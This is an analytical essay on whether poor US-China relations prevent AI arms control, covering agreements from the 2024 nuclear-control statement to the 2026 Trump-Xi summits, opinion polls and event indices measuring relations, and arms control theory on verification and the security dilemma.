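# The low in US-China relations and its weight among the drivers of AI arms control

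## What the claim says and what counts as AI arms control

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and since 2023 their governments have held talks, with long gaps between them, about restraining the most dangerous uses of AI. In the mid-2020s many analysts thought relations between the two countries were at a historical low, and some concluded that they could not agree to limit AI until relations improved. Others replied that states make arms control agreements with rivals because they have little need for them with friends, and that shared danger, relative power and the means of checking compliance matter more than how good relations are.

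The timing of US-China agreements on AI is the reverse of what one would expect if the mood between the two countries determined whether they agreed to limits. In November 2024, when American public feeling towards China was near its coldest, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Xi met President Donald Trump three times, on conspicuously friendly terms, and the two governments started an AI dialogue and agreed on a line for warning each other of AI incidents, but by early December they had published no limit on AI.

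The United States and China may have an unpublished limit on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their meeting in Shenzhen the day before, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi asked both sides to keep AI under human control but mentions no rule for armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary doesn't mention one either, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). Until a text appears, this is an understanding that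 only the US side has described as a military rule.

### The terms

Arms control is any agreed restraint between potential enemies on developing, deploying or using weapons, from a shared rule of conduct to a verified treaty. AI arms control applies such restraint to military uses of AI, or to advanced AI systems that could threaten another state.

The word "agreed" excludes restraint that rests on threats alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) similarly defines military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous military applications. But its prominent example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. This is deterrence, which might push governments to negotiate but is not itself an agreement. The words "potential enemies"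 exclude the G7's guidance on generative AI, however strict, because the G7 is a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may own. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control itself, and point to these measures as the Cold War tool that can already be used. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A hotline needs little verification because it doesn't prohibit anything.

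Official talks (Track 1) are between governments. Unofficial talks (Track 2) are between experts who cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, and mixed talks (Track 1.5) include both officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) summarises a round of mixed talks in which Chinese agencies and think tanks met US participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing in August 2026.

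Only governments can conclude arms control agreements, but unofficial and mixed talks can help prepare them. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) describe unofficial talks on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had hosted for more than five years. The talks produced a running glossary of AI terms so that later negotiators might use them with the same meaning. Camp and Bachman also see unofficial and mixed talks as a stopgap if competition closes the official ones.

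### Military AI and frontier AI

Limits on military AI would apply to systems that armed forces own. They would cover uses such as autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, and AI in nuclear command and control (the people, systems and procedures through which a state orders a nuclear strike). Limits on frontier AI would cover how developers train and test the most capable general-purpose models, when they release them, and who gets access. Private companies build most of these models and sell them to civilians, so a government that promised to limit frontier AI would be promising to restrain its own industry.

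Specialists disagree about whether military or frontier AI is easier to make progress on. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, call military AI the "most tractable issue". They argue that both countries want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas American and Chinese firms are competing for the same markets. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors offers the clearest opening, and most of that misuse is a frontier AI problem.

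Military and civilian AI also overlap. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to put frontier models into military tools. They propose limiting computing power for military AI only, which would spare civilian developers, but they concede elsewhere that civilian and military applications are hard to tell apart. Such a cap would require inspectors to make that distinction, and they might not be able to.

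### A ladder of agreements

Agreements differ in how much each side gives up and how much it must take on trust. Ranked from least to most demanding, they form a ladder of six rungs:

1. In a joint statement, governments declare a common position. The November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear use is the example.
2. An incident channel lets one side warn the other that something has gone wrong. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set one up for AI, in near-identical wording that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both.
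3. In an exchange of testing practice, each side describes how it checks models for danger. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected such an exchange on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet behind Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
4. A rule of conduct tells forces how to behave when they meet. The US and Chinese militaries already have one for ships and aircraft, and they reviewed a year of its working in Shanghai in November 2026, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) records.
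5. A numerical or capability limit caps what a state may have. New START capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026; a ceiling on computing power for military AI would be the nearest equivalent.
6. A verified treaty adds agreed means of checking. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

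The second and third rungs are confidence-building measures. Arms control in the strict sense begins at the fourth, and the top two rungs often come together, as in New START, which also had inspections. The 2024 agreement doesn't fit neatly on one rung. It is only a statement in form, but it contains a rule about using weapons, which makes it a minimal kind of arms control. Stokes and Remler wanted experts to work out how to implement it in practice, which suggests the leaders had left much open.

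The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is even harder to classify. Its content is a rule of conduct, but so far it is less formal than a joint statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. A commander might approve a whole campaign or confirm each strike, and either would involve a human.

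Even the second rung is only partly in place. It is unclear from public statements who will staff the AI incident channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bad relations need not block every kind of agreement equally. Even if China had been insincere in 2024 when it promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, the United States would have lost little by making the same promise, because it had already committed itself to this in 2022. But if one side secretly broke a cap on military computing power, the side that complied could be weaker in a war, so distrust should matter more for more demanding agreements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, see room for the least demanding measures. They draw on a long-standing consultation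 between the two militaries on safety at sea, and find that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

Even modest agreements can fail for reasons other than hostility. In 2023 China declined to sign an American-led declaration of general principles on responsible military use of AI, and gave no public reason. Camp and Bachman suspect that China was reluctant to limit its military options, and note that it accepted the narrower nuclear commitment a year later.

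### Three readings of "relations are too bad"

The claim that US-China relations are too bad for AI arms control can mean that hostility rules out an agreement, or that it makes one harder to reach. Someone who quotes the claim to dispute it may mean that hostility is a reason to negotiate.

On the veto reading, the two countries can agree on nothing until relations mend, however grave the shared danger. Camp and Bachman allow for this possibility when they propose Britain and Japan as partners in case "deteriorating bilateral relations" rule out collaboration with China. Xiao holds a milder version, in which progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". The 2024 agreement is strong evidence that bad relations do not block every agreement. They could still block the upper rungs, which the two countries have never reached on AI, whether relations were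 good or bad. The friendly summits of 2026 do not refute the veto reading either, because good relations could be necessary for agreement without being sufficient.

If hostility makes arms control harder but not impossible, other motives can outweigh it. Dealing with an adversary hurts leaders politically, and their negotiators demand more proof and suspect more traps, but they will accept this for a large enough gain. Stokes and Remler reason this way when they treat China's poor compliance with earlier commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, as grounds for vigilance but still recommend talks. Some of Xiao's advice would reduce these difficulties, such as not imposing new sanctions just before a dialogue. Unless someone measures the motives separately, though, this reading can explain any outcome, because we can attribute a failed negotiation to too much hostility and a successful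 one to strong motives.

The third reading reverses the claim, holding that a means of communicating is more valuable when relations are worse. Fujimoto and Benz draw on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that war is not a zero-sum game, because enemies can both gain by avoiding its worst outcomes. Xiao argues that when trust is low, a government that sees a false warning or a misdirected AI cyber operation has little time or information to tell an accident from an attack, and may retaliate.

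Hostility can make a deal both more valuable and harder to reach, so the second and third readings are compatible. They differ over which effect is larger, and the answer may well depend on the rung. As hostility grows, a warning line quickly becomes more valuable and barely harder to agree on. A verified cap becomes harder to agree on because each side would have to open military programmes to inspectors from the country it most distrusts.

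"Relations" can mean the rapport between leaders or the relations between states. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Rapport between leaders is a poor proxy for relations between states, and to that extent the 2026 half of the puzzle is weaker than it looks.

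### The other drivers

Four other influences bear on whether agreement comes:

- Shared danger gives rivals a common interest, such as keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, the aim Bessent gave for talks in May 2026 in Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.
- Relative advantage makes a leader wary of any limit that might freeze or expose its lead.
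- The ability to verify decides which promises are worth having, and Fujimoto and Benz know of no method for checking whether an advanced model would make catastrophically escalatory decisions.
- Domestic politics sets what leaders can offer and what their agencies can carry out; without capable agencies, warns Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a summit endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process".

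These are hard to separate from hostility in practice. At the September 2026 summit, Trump treated Xi with unusual warmth but still ruled out "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He explained that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In the same remarks, he said that China wanted to stop American progress. A lead is worth guarding mainly against a country one distrusts, so a refusal based on relative advantage may also involve some hostility.

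## How low relations fell, and how far they have recovered

Whether US-China relations reached a "historical low" in the mid-2020s depends on the measure and the period of comparison. American opinion of China was least favorable in 2023 and 2024, the two militaries had the least contact in the year or so after August 2022, and the trade war peaked in 2025. Relations were much worse from 1950 to 1971, when the two countries fought a war in Korea and had no diplomatic relations. The phrase therefore holds at most for the period since 1979, when they established diplomatic ties, and even then it describes how long relations stayed bad better than how bad they became.

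### What Americans and Chinese think of each other

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2005 whether they have a favourable or unfavourable view of China. The favourable share was 52% in 2011 and 38% in 2018, then fell to 14% in 2023, the lowest in the series. It had recovered to 27% in a March 2026 survey of 3,507 respondents, although 71% still had an unfavourable view (Pew Research Center, *Americans views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, 2026).

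Part of the fall comes from a change of method. Pew moved from telephone interviews to an online panel, and when it ran both in spring 2020, 27% of phone respondents had a favourable view but only 19% of the panel did. If that eight-point gap held in other years, favourable opinion fell by about 30 points between 2011 and 2023 rather than 38, and by 2026 it was nearly back to its 2018 level.

Americans who dislike China don't necessarily see it as an enemy. Pew also asks whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, and 42% chose "enemy" in 2024. That share fell to 33% in 2025 and 28% in January 2026, when Pew surveyed 8,512 people and 60% chose "competitor". But the "enemy" share can change quickly. It fell from 35% in January 2022 to 25% that March, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, then rose to 38% in 2023. The parties remain far apart, with 44% of Republicans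 and 14% of Democrats calling China an enemy in January 2026.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asks people to rate their feelings towards China from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports an average of 26 in August 2024, the Council's lowest ever, and 39 in July 2026, its highest since 2020. By then 57% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40% preferred to limit the growth of its power, but 63% of Trump's most committed supporters preferred to limit it. Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*, describes a similar trend on Pew's own 0-to-100 scale, which 1,168 people used to rate China in September 2026. Feelings have warmed since 2021 but are still cold overall.

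These polls measure the public mood that American politicians face, but they are a poor guide to what the two governments are doing. Americans' views of China were most negative in 2023 and 2024, while Biden's officials were rebuilding contact with Beijing. Those views then improved between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the worst of the trade war.

Chinese views of the United States are harder to track over time. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and region. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 73% of respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, and most of them cited American influence over trade and the world economy as one source of the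 threat. If Washington started another trade war, 62% would want their government to retaliate even if that hurt China's economy. But 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade deal eventually.

This was the survey's first full round, so it can't show whether 73% is high or low by past standards. People in China may also be reluctant to depart from the official line when a survey company asks about a foreign rival. But a separate survey by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, had similar results. Respondents in its *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, but they still supported trade with it.

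### Broken and restored contact

Biden's officials believed they had taken over a relationship in "free fall" in January 2021, according to *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 of them. Their first high-level meeting with Chinese counterparts, in Anchorage that March, was contentious, and their diplomacy with Beijing made little progress for two years.

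The clearest rupture came in August 2022, when China cancelled several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. These included talks between the two countries' military commanders, talks between their defence officials, and regular consultations on safety at sea. In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States for days. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, and an American fighter jet shot it down. By then the two militaries had few working channels for handling an accident, although their ships and aircraft were still operating close to each other in the western Pacific.

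Relations began to recover later in 2023. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, revived a private channel that helped prepare a summit between Biden and Xi near San Francisco that November. In April 2024 the two militaries resumed the consultations on safety at sea, and at the end of May the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore. Chivvis and Hsia credit this diplomacy with better crisis management and renewed Chinese help against the fentanyl trade, though they acknowledge that their interviewees may have presented their own work too favourably.

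One channel closed again while the others were recovering. In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This episode most directly supports the claim that relations are too bad for arms control, because China withheld the talks over an unrelated dispute. Yet Biden and Xi still made their short statement on AI and nuclear weapons four months later. The suspension did remove the meetings at which officials could have worked out something more detailed, and that loss would matter more on the upper rungs of the ladder.

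### The trade war and the truce

Trump put a 10% tariff on Chinese imports in February 2025 and ordered another 10% in March, according to Beijing Review's *Pacific Dialogue*. In April the two governments kept raising tariffs in response to each other. The American rate rose to over 150%, according to *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* by Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who worked on Asia in Barack Obama's White House. Talks in May led to a 90-day pause and talks in June to a further agreement, but disputes over technology and minerals continued.

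Tensions peaked in the autumn. In late September Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies it had already blacklisted. In October China responded with its strictest controls yet on rare earths, a group of minerals that many industries need for magnets and other components. China processes 92% of the world's rare earths and makes 93% of the magnets, according to *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). The new rules required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export anything containing even a trace of Chinese rare earths, including goods that never passed through China. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

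On 30 October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the rare earth controls, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. Both also suspended their special port fees on each other's ships, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* ("Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce"). The United States halved its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%, which brought its overall rate on Chinese goods down to 47%, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump méltatja a kínai alkut, ami szakértők szerint csak tűzszünet* (2025). Trump also dropped the 100% tariff he had threatened. China promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by January and up to 25 million tonnes a year after that.

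Trump and Xi have since extended the truce, which now expires on 10 January 2027.

Specialists did not at first treat the truce as a recovery. Lin and colleagues surveyed 79 former US officials and China experts in December 2025, and 57% of them disagreed that relations were more stable than a year earlier, while 26% agreed. About a third thought that neither side was likely to keep its Busan commitments. They may have been thinking of a trade deal from Trump's first term, under which China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy. Chas Freeman, a former US assistant secretary of defence, was more hopeful. He told China Daily that 2025 had begun with "a severe collapse in our relationship" and was closing with some recovery (Zhao, 2026, *Highs and lows mark China-US ties in 2025*). The same article cites the Chinese political scientist Zheng Yongnian, who warned against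 concluding that relations had bottomed out.

The speed with which the United States and China reached a truce in October 2025 is some evidence that hostility can push rivals into a deal. Less than a month after China announced its strictest controls, the two leaders agreed to suspend them. Medeiros thinks they stopped because neither liked the prospect of an economic disaster, and he calls trade talks "the arms control of the 21st century". The comparison is imperfect because a breach of an AI limit would be much harder to spot than a breach of the trade truce. Each government could see straight away whether the other had lifted a tariff or a port fee, and could restore its own within days.

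### Scores built from news and events

Several researchers have tried to reduce the whole relationship to one number. In *U.S.-China Tension*, Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) count the articles published each month in seven leading American newspapers that mention both countries, a contentious issue between them and a phrase that indicates tension. They divide each paper's count by the total number of articles it published, adjust the results to a common scale, add them up and set the average from January 1993 to September 2023 at 100.

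The index spikes in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. It has stayed above average since 2015 and reached its highest point in March 2020, when the two governments were blaming each other for the COVID-19 pandemic. Rogers and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers gave very similar results, and that the index was correlated with how often the two countries voted differently at the United Nations. But the index measures what American editors thought worth printing and ends before the 2025 trade war, so it cannot show whether relations were worse in 2020 or 2025.

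Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, score events instead. They had a language model with web search list the major political events between each pair of countries in each year from 1950 to 2024. The model gave each event a score from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for extreme cooperation. For the United States and China in 2024 it found seven:

| Event in 2024 | Score |
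|---|---|
| Defence ministers meet in Singapore | +4.5 |
| Militaries resume talks on safety at sea | +4.0 |
| Blinken visits China | +3.0 |
| United States raises tariffs | −6.5 |
| United States sanctions Chinese firms for supplying Russia | −7.0 |
| United States adds Chinese firms to its export blacklist | −7.0 |
| China holds large military exercises around Taiwan | −8.0 |

These average −2.4, which becomes −0.24 on the final scale from −1 to +1. Because relations have a memory, Fan and colleagues then blend each year's average with the past. If the number of events is the same every year, the formula comes to

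score this year = 0.7 × score last year + 0.3 × average of this year's events

A single bad year therefore moves the score less than a third of the way. Even so, the US-China score fell by about 0.26 around the start of the first trade war in 2018, a large drop of roughly one standard deviation across relationships between major economies.

With so few events, the yearly average depends heavily on which ones the model picks. Without the defence ministers' meeting, for example, the average for 2024 would have been −3.6 instead of −2.4. Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, tested a companion database by having research assistants list and score events for 200 cases without seeing the model's answers. Their yearly scores correlated with the model's at 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.76 between the assistants themselves, and only three of the model's 856 events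 were fabricated. When the assistants and the model disagreed, an important reason was that they had chosen different events.

Other indices use far more events. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains nearly 1.8 million events since 1979, drawn from a project that codes news reports automatically. The Political Relations Index draws on the same project and uses the same scale from −10 to +10, with separate scores for how each government behaves towards the other. The China Story's *China and the Quad countries* puts the US-China score at 1.3 in 2010 and 2.5 in 2012. By 2020 China's score towards the United States had dropped below zero for the first time in the decade, and the American score towards China was also at its lowest, though it had fallen less. These numbers look small because routine news far outnumbers serious events. When Fan compared databases, the yearly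 averages from automatic coding fell by only 0.12 points in years of documented conflict, against 1.47 in his own database. A drop from 2.5 to below zero may therefore reflect a worse deterioration than it suggests.

Put side by side, the measures give four different years for the low:

| Source | What it measures | Worst point | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | Tension in US newspapers, 1993 to 2023 | March 2020 | Above average when the series ended |
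| The China Story | China's behaviour towards the US, 2010 to 2020 | 2020, below zero | Same (series ends) |
| Pew Research Center | Americans with a favourable view of China | 2023, 14% | 27% in March 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | Americans who call China an enemy | 2024, 42% | 28% in January 2026 |
| Kafura | American warmth towards China, 0 to 100 | August 2024, 26 | 39 in July 2026 |
| Medeiros; Infostart | US tariffs on Chinese goods | Spring 2025, over 150% | 47% after the October 2025 truce |

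Military contact would add a fifth, since it was at its worst between August 2022 and late 2023. This measure is probably the most relevant to AI arms control, because governments cannot negotiate limits without meeting. It also makes the November 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons less surprising, because leaders, diplomats and military officers had been talking again for about a year by then. The agreement is good evidence that two governments can reach agreement while their publics are hostile, but weaker evidence that they can do so when official contact has broken down.

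### How the low compares with earlier ones

Most of these series are too short to justify calling the low "historical". Pew's begins in 2005 and the newspaper index in 1993, so neither covers the Korean War or 1989.

From late 1950 to 1953 Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. In the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, American officials considered using nuclear weapons against China. The United States kept up a trade embargo until 1971, and the two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, although their ambassadors in Europe met occasionally after 1955. Rogers and colleagues cite a history of American attitudes to China that sums up the period after 1949 as "hostility". Relations in the 2020s have not come near that low. Even at the height of the 2025 trade war, both countries had working embassies and were still negotiating.

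Before the recent low, the worst point in US-China relations since 1979 was 1989. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square that June, the United States stopped arms sales to China and suspended high-level contacts. The break was arguably as sharp as the one in August 2022. But President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing within a month, and the two governments had spent the previous decade on the same side against the Soviet Union. In Fan's map of world relations in 1980, China is closer to the Western countries than to the Soviet bloc. By 2024, China and Russia are both apart from the cluster around the United States.

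The 2001 crisis was dangerous but short. The Chinese pilot died in the collision near Hainan island, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days before the two governments agreed on wording that let them go home. After August 2022, the two governments took more than a year to restore regular military contact. The troubles of the 2020s differ from earlier crises mainly in that they lasted longer and affected more parts of the relationship, from trade and technology to military contact and public opinion.

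### After Shenzhen

Relations between the leaders were much better by the time they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times. Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. They had already met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The two countries have set up a Board of Trade, which held its first session by video on 13 November, and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

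The underlying disputes have changed much less. On Taiwan, according to the Chinese government's account, Xi warned Washington to avoid a serious setback in relations, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the long-standing American formula and falls short of "opposes", the word Beijing wants. Even after the Busan truce, 41% of the specialists surveyed by Lin and colleagues thought the risk of a US-China war over Taiwan in the next three years had risen since the year before, while 24% thought it had fallen.

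Trade is unsettled too. China is on track with its soybean purchases for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised to buy, and its rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls "strategic stability", but have published no timetable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the unfinished tariff deal, new American limits on AI chips and the changed politics of Washington among the threats to the détente.

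Before the year's summits began, Medeiros argued that the détente was unlikely to last because the two countries' interests conflict on security, technology and the economy. He also argued that heavy Republican losses in the November midterm elections might lead Trump to turn against China, as he had in 2020. Republicans did lose heavily, but Trump was as friendly as before at Shenzhen two weeks later. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the elections had not changed Trump's basic approach. Two weeks is a short time in which to judge Medeiros's prediction, and the truce expires on 10 January, a week after the new Congress convenes.

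## What theory says hostility does to the chance of agreement

Theorists have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether enemies can limit their weapons by agreement. Much depends on whether they assume the hostility comes from fear or from ambition. A state that fears its rival can gain from mutual limits, but one that intends to defeat its rival will want to keep the weapons it needs to do so. Opinion polls and summits give little evidence of which motive drives a government.

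### Cooperation between enemies

In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book about when rivals sign agreements, Vaynman calls this the most generally accepted definition. It includes measures against accidental war, such as hotlines, as well as agreed restraint.

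In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling described arms control as an extension of traditional strategy in which a state works with its potential enemy to reduce dangers they share. On this view, hostility gives arms control its purpose. He was not sure that arms control meant fewer weapons. If two countries each make their missiles harder to destroy, for example, both have less reason to fire first in a crisis, even though they have as many missiles as before.

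The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only when nobody needs it. According to the book's description on LibraryCat, his "Arms Control Paradox" is that nations lose interest in arms control as they become more motivated to fight each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, similarly argues that opponents with hostile aims won't limit capabilities they consider critical to those aims. It also complains that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks Americans are prone to this mistake because they expect patience and logic to overcome fundamental disagreements.

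Gray's paradox is persuasive about a government that has decided on war or wants to keep the option open. If Beijing expected to fight a war over Taiwan and thought AI-guided drones would decide it, it would be unlikely to give them up in an agreement. But Gray is too quick to infer a wish to fight from hostility. Two governments can each expect an attack that neither intends, and both then need a limit and could benefit from one. The paradox is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that any rivals who reached an agreement weren't hostile enough to need it.

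Vaynman has counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states, so such agreements are rare but clearly possible. Her count doesn't show how often bitter rivals agree, though, because it includes terms that victors imposed on losers and deals between states with fairly good relations.

Rivals may even sign agreements to compete. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer distinguishes three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A government that wants an advantage will try to limit the weapons its rival is best at making. Hostility strengthens that motive, which is another reason to doubt that it always reduces interest in agreement. Both sides still have to think the deal is good for them, which is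 harder when one leads in most of the technology under discussion.

### The security dilemma

Peaceful states can end up in an arms race through a security dilemma, an idea the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. As *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) summarises his reasoning, no authority stands above states to protect them, and they can't be sure of each other's intentions. Each therefore arms for its own protection, which makes the others feel less safe and arm too, and all of them become less secure.

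Xiao sees the same pattern in US-China competition over AI. Washington justifies its export controls on national security grounds, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China. Chinese industrial plans such as "Made in China 2025" similarly alarmed American officials.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on technology. In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis asked whether attack has an advantage over defence and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the difference is visible, a state can protect itself without frightening others. But even states that want only to be left alone have reason to arm, and perhaps to strike first, when attack is easier and all weapons look alike.

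AI may be an unfavourable case on both counts. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. They also discuss the fear that a sudden jump in AI could let one country find and destroy another's submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures to work even against a very capable AI. But Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) yet, and they want Washington to avoid provoking it into doing so.

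Xiao concludes that for the United States and China "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". If she is right, the poor state of relations is close to decisive. But a state needs to trust its rival less when it can see what the rival is doing.

### Why rivals refuse to be watched

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, agree that states fear secret cheating but don't think this fear can explain why agreements are rare, because a government can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access. If monitoring exposes any violation immediately, there is "no need for trust", and it doesn't matter whether the rival has aggressive aims. They argue that agreements are rare because access close enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that would be useful in a war.

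They show this with a model of bargaining between two states. State B could build up its arms. State A could respond with an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. In each round A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm in secret. If B succeeds in arming, it can demand a larger share. Under an arms control deal, A makes more generous offers and B agrees not to arm. The deal has to meet two requirements:

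- **Transparency.** B must be likely enough to be caught that secret arming isn't worth trying.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much about B that A would rather attack it, or win an arms race against it, than keep the deal.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. Any level between the two will support a deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off without the arms race.

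Coe and Vaynman find that the two states can always make a deal when monitoring gives A no military advantage, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating as it happened and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

An agreement needs more monitoring when a state could arm fast, when cheating would greatly shift the balance of power, and when weapons resemble civilian products. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less if everyone already has some. By the same reasoning, a high limit on military computing power would need less monitoring than a ban on military AI.

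Hostility can reduce the most monitoring a state will accept just when its rival is demanding more. In the 1990s the United States demanded access to Saddam Hussein's palaces while it was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam kept obstructing inspectors because what they saw could help plotters reach him. American officials thought he must be hiding weapons. Inspections of the same palaces would have been much less risky for Saddam if the United States had had no interest in removing him.

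Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to the period between the world wars and to the Cold War. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and the documents show officials worrying about what inspectors might learn. This is good evidence that the problem is real and common, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome each time, rather than domestic politics or a wish for superiority.

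### Technologies that resist limits

Some technologies make this conflict between transparency and security worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the two versions look alike, a state needs closer inspection to detect cheating. An inspector who looks at one application of a widely used technology is likely to learn about many others.

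Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Several changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases. The outcomes differ by category, as these examples show:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits with little or restricted inspection |
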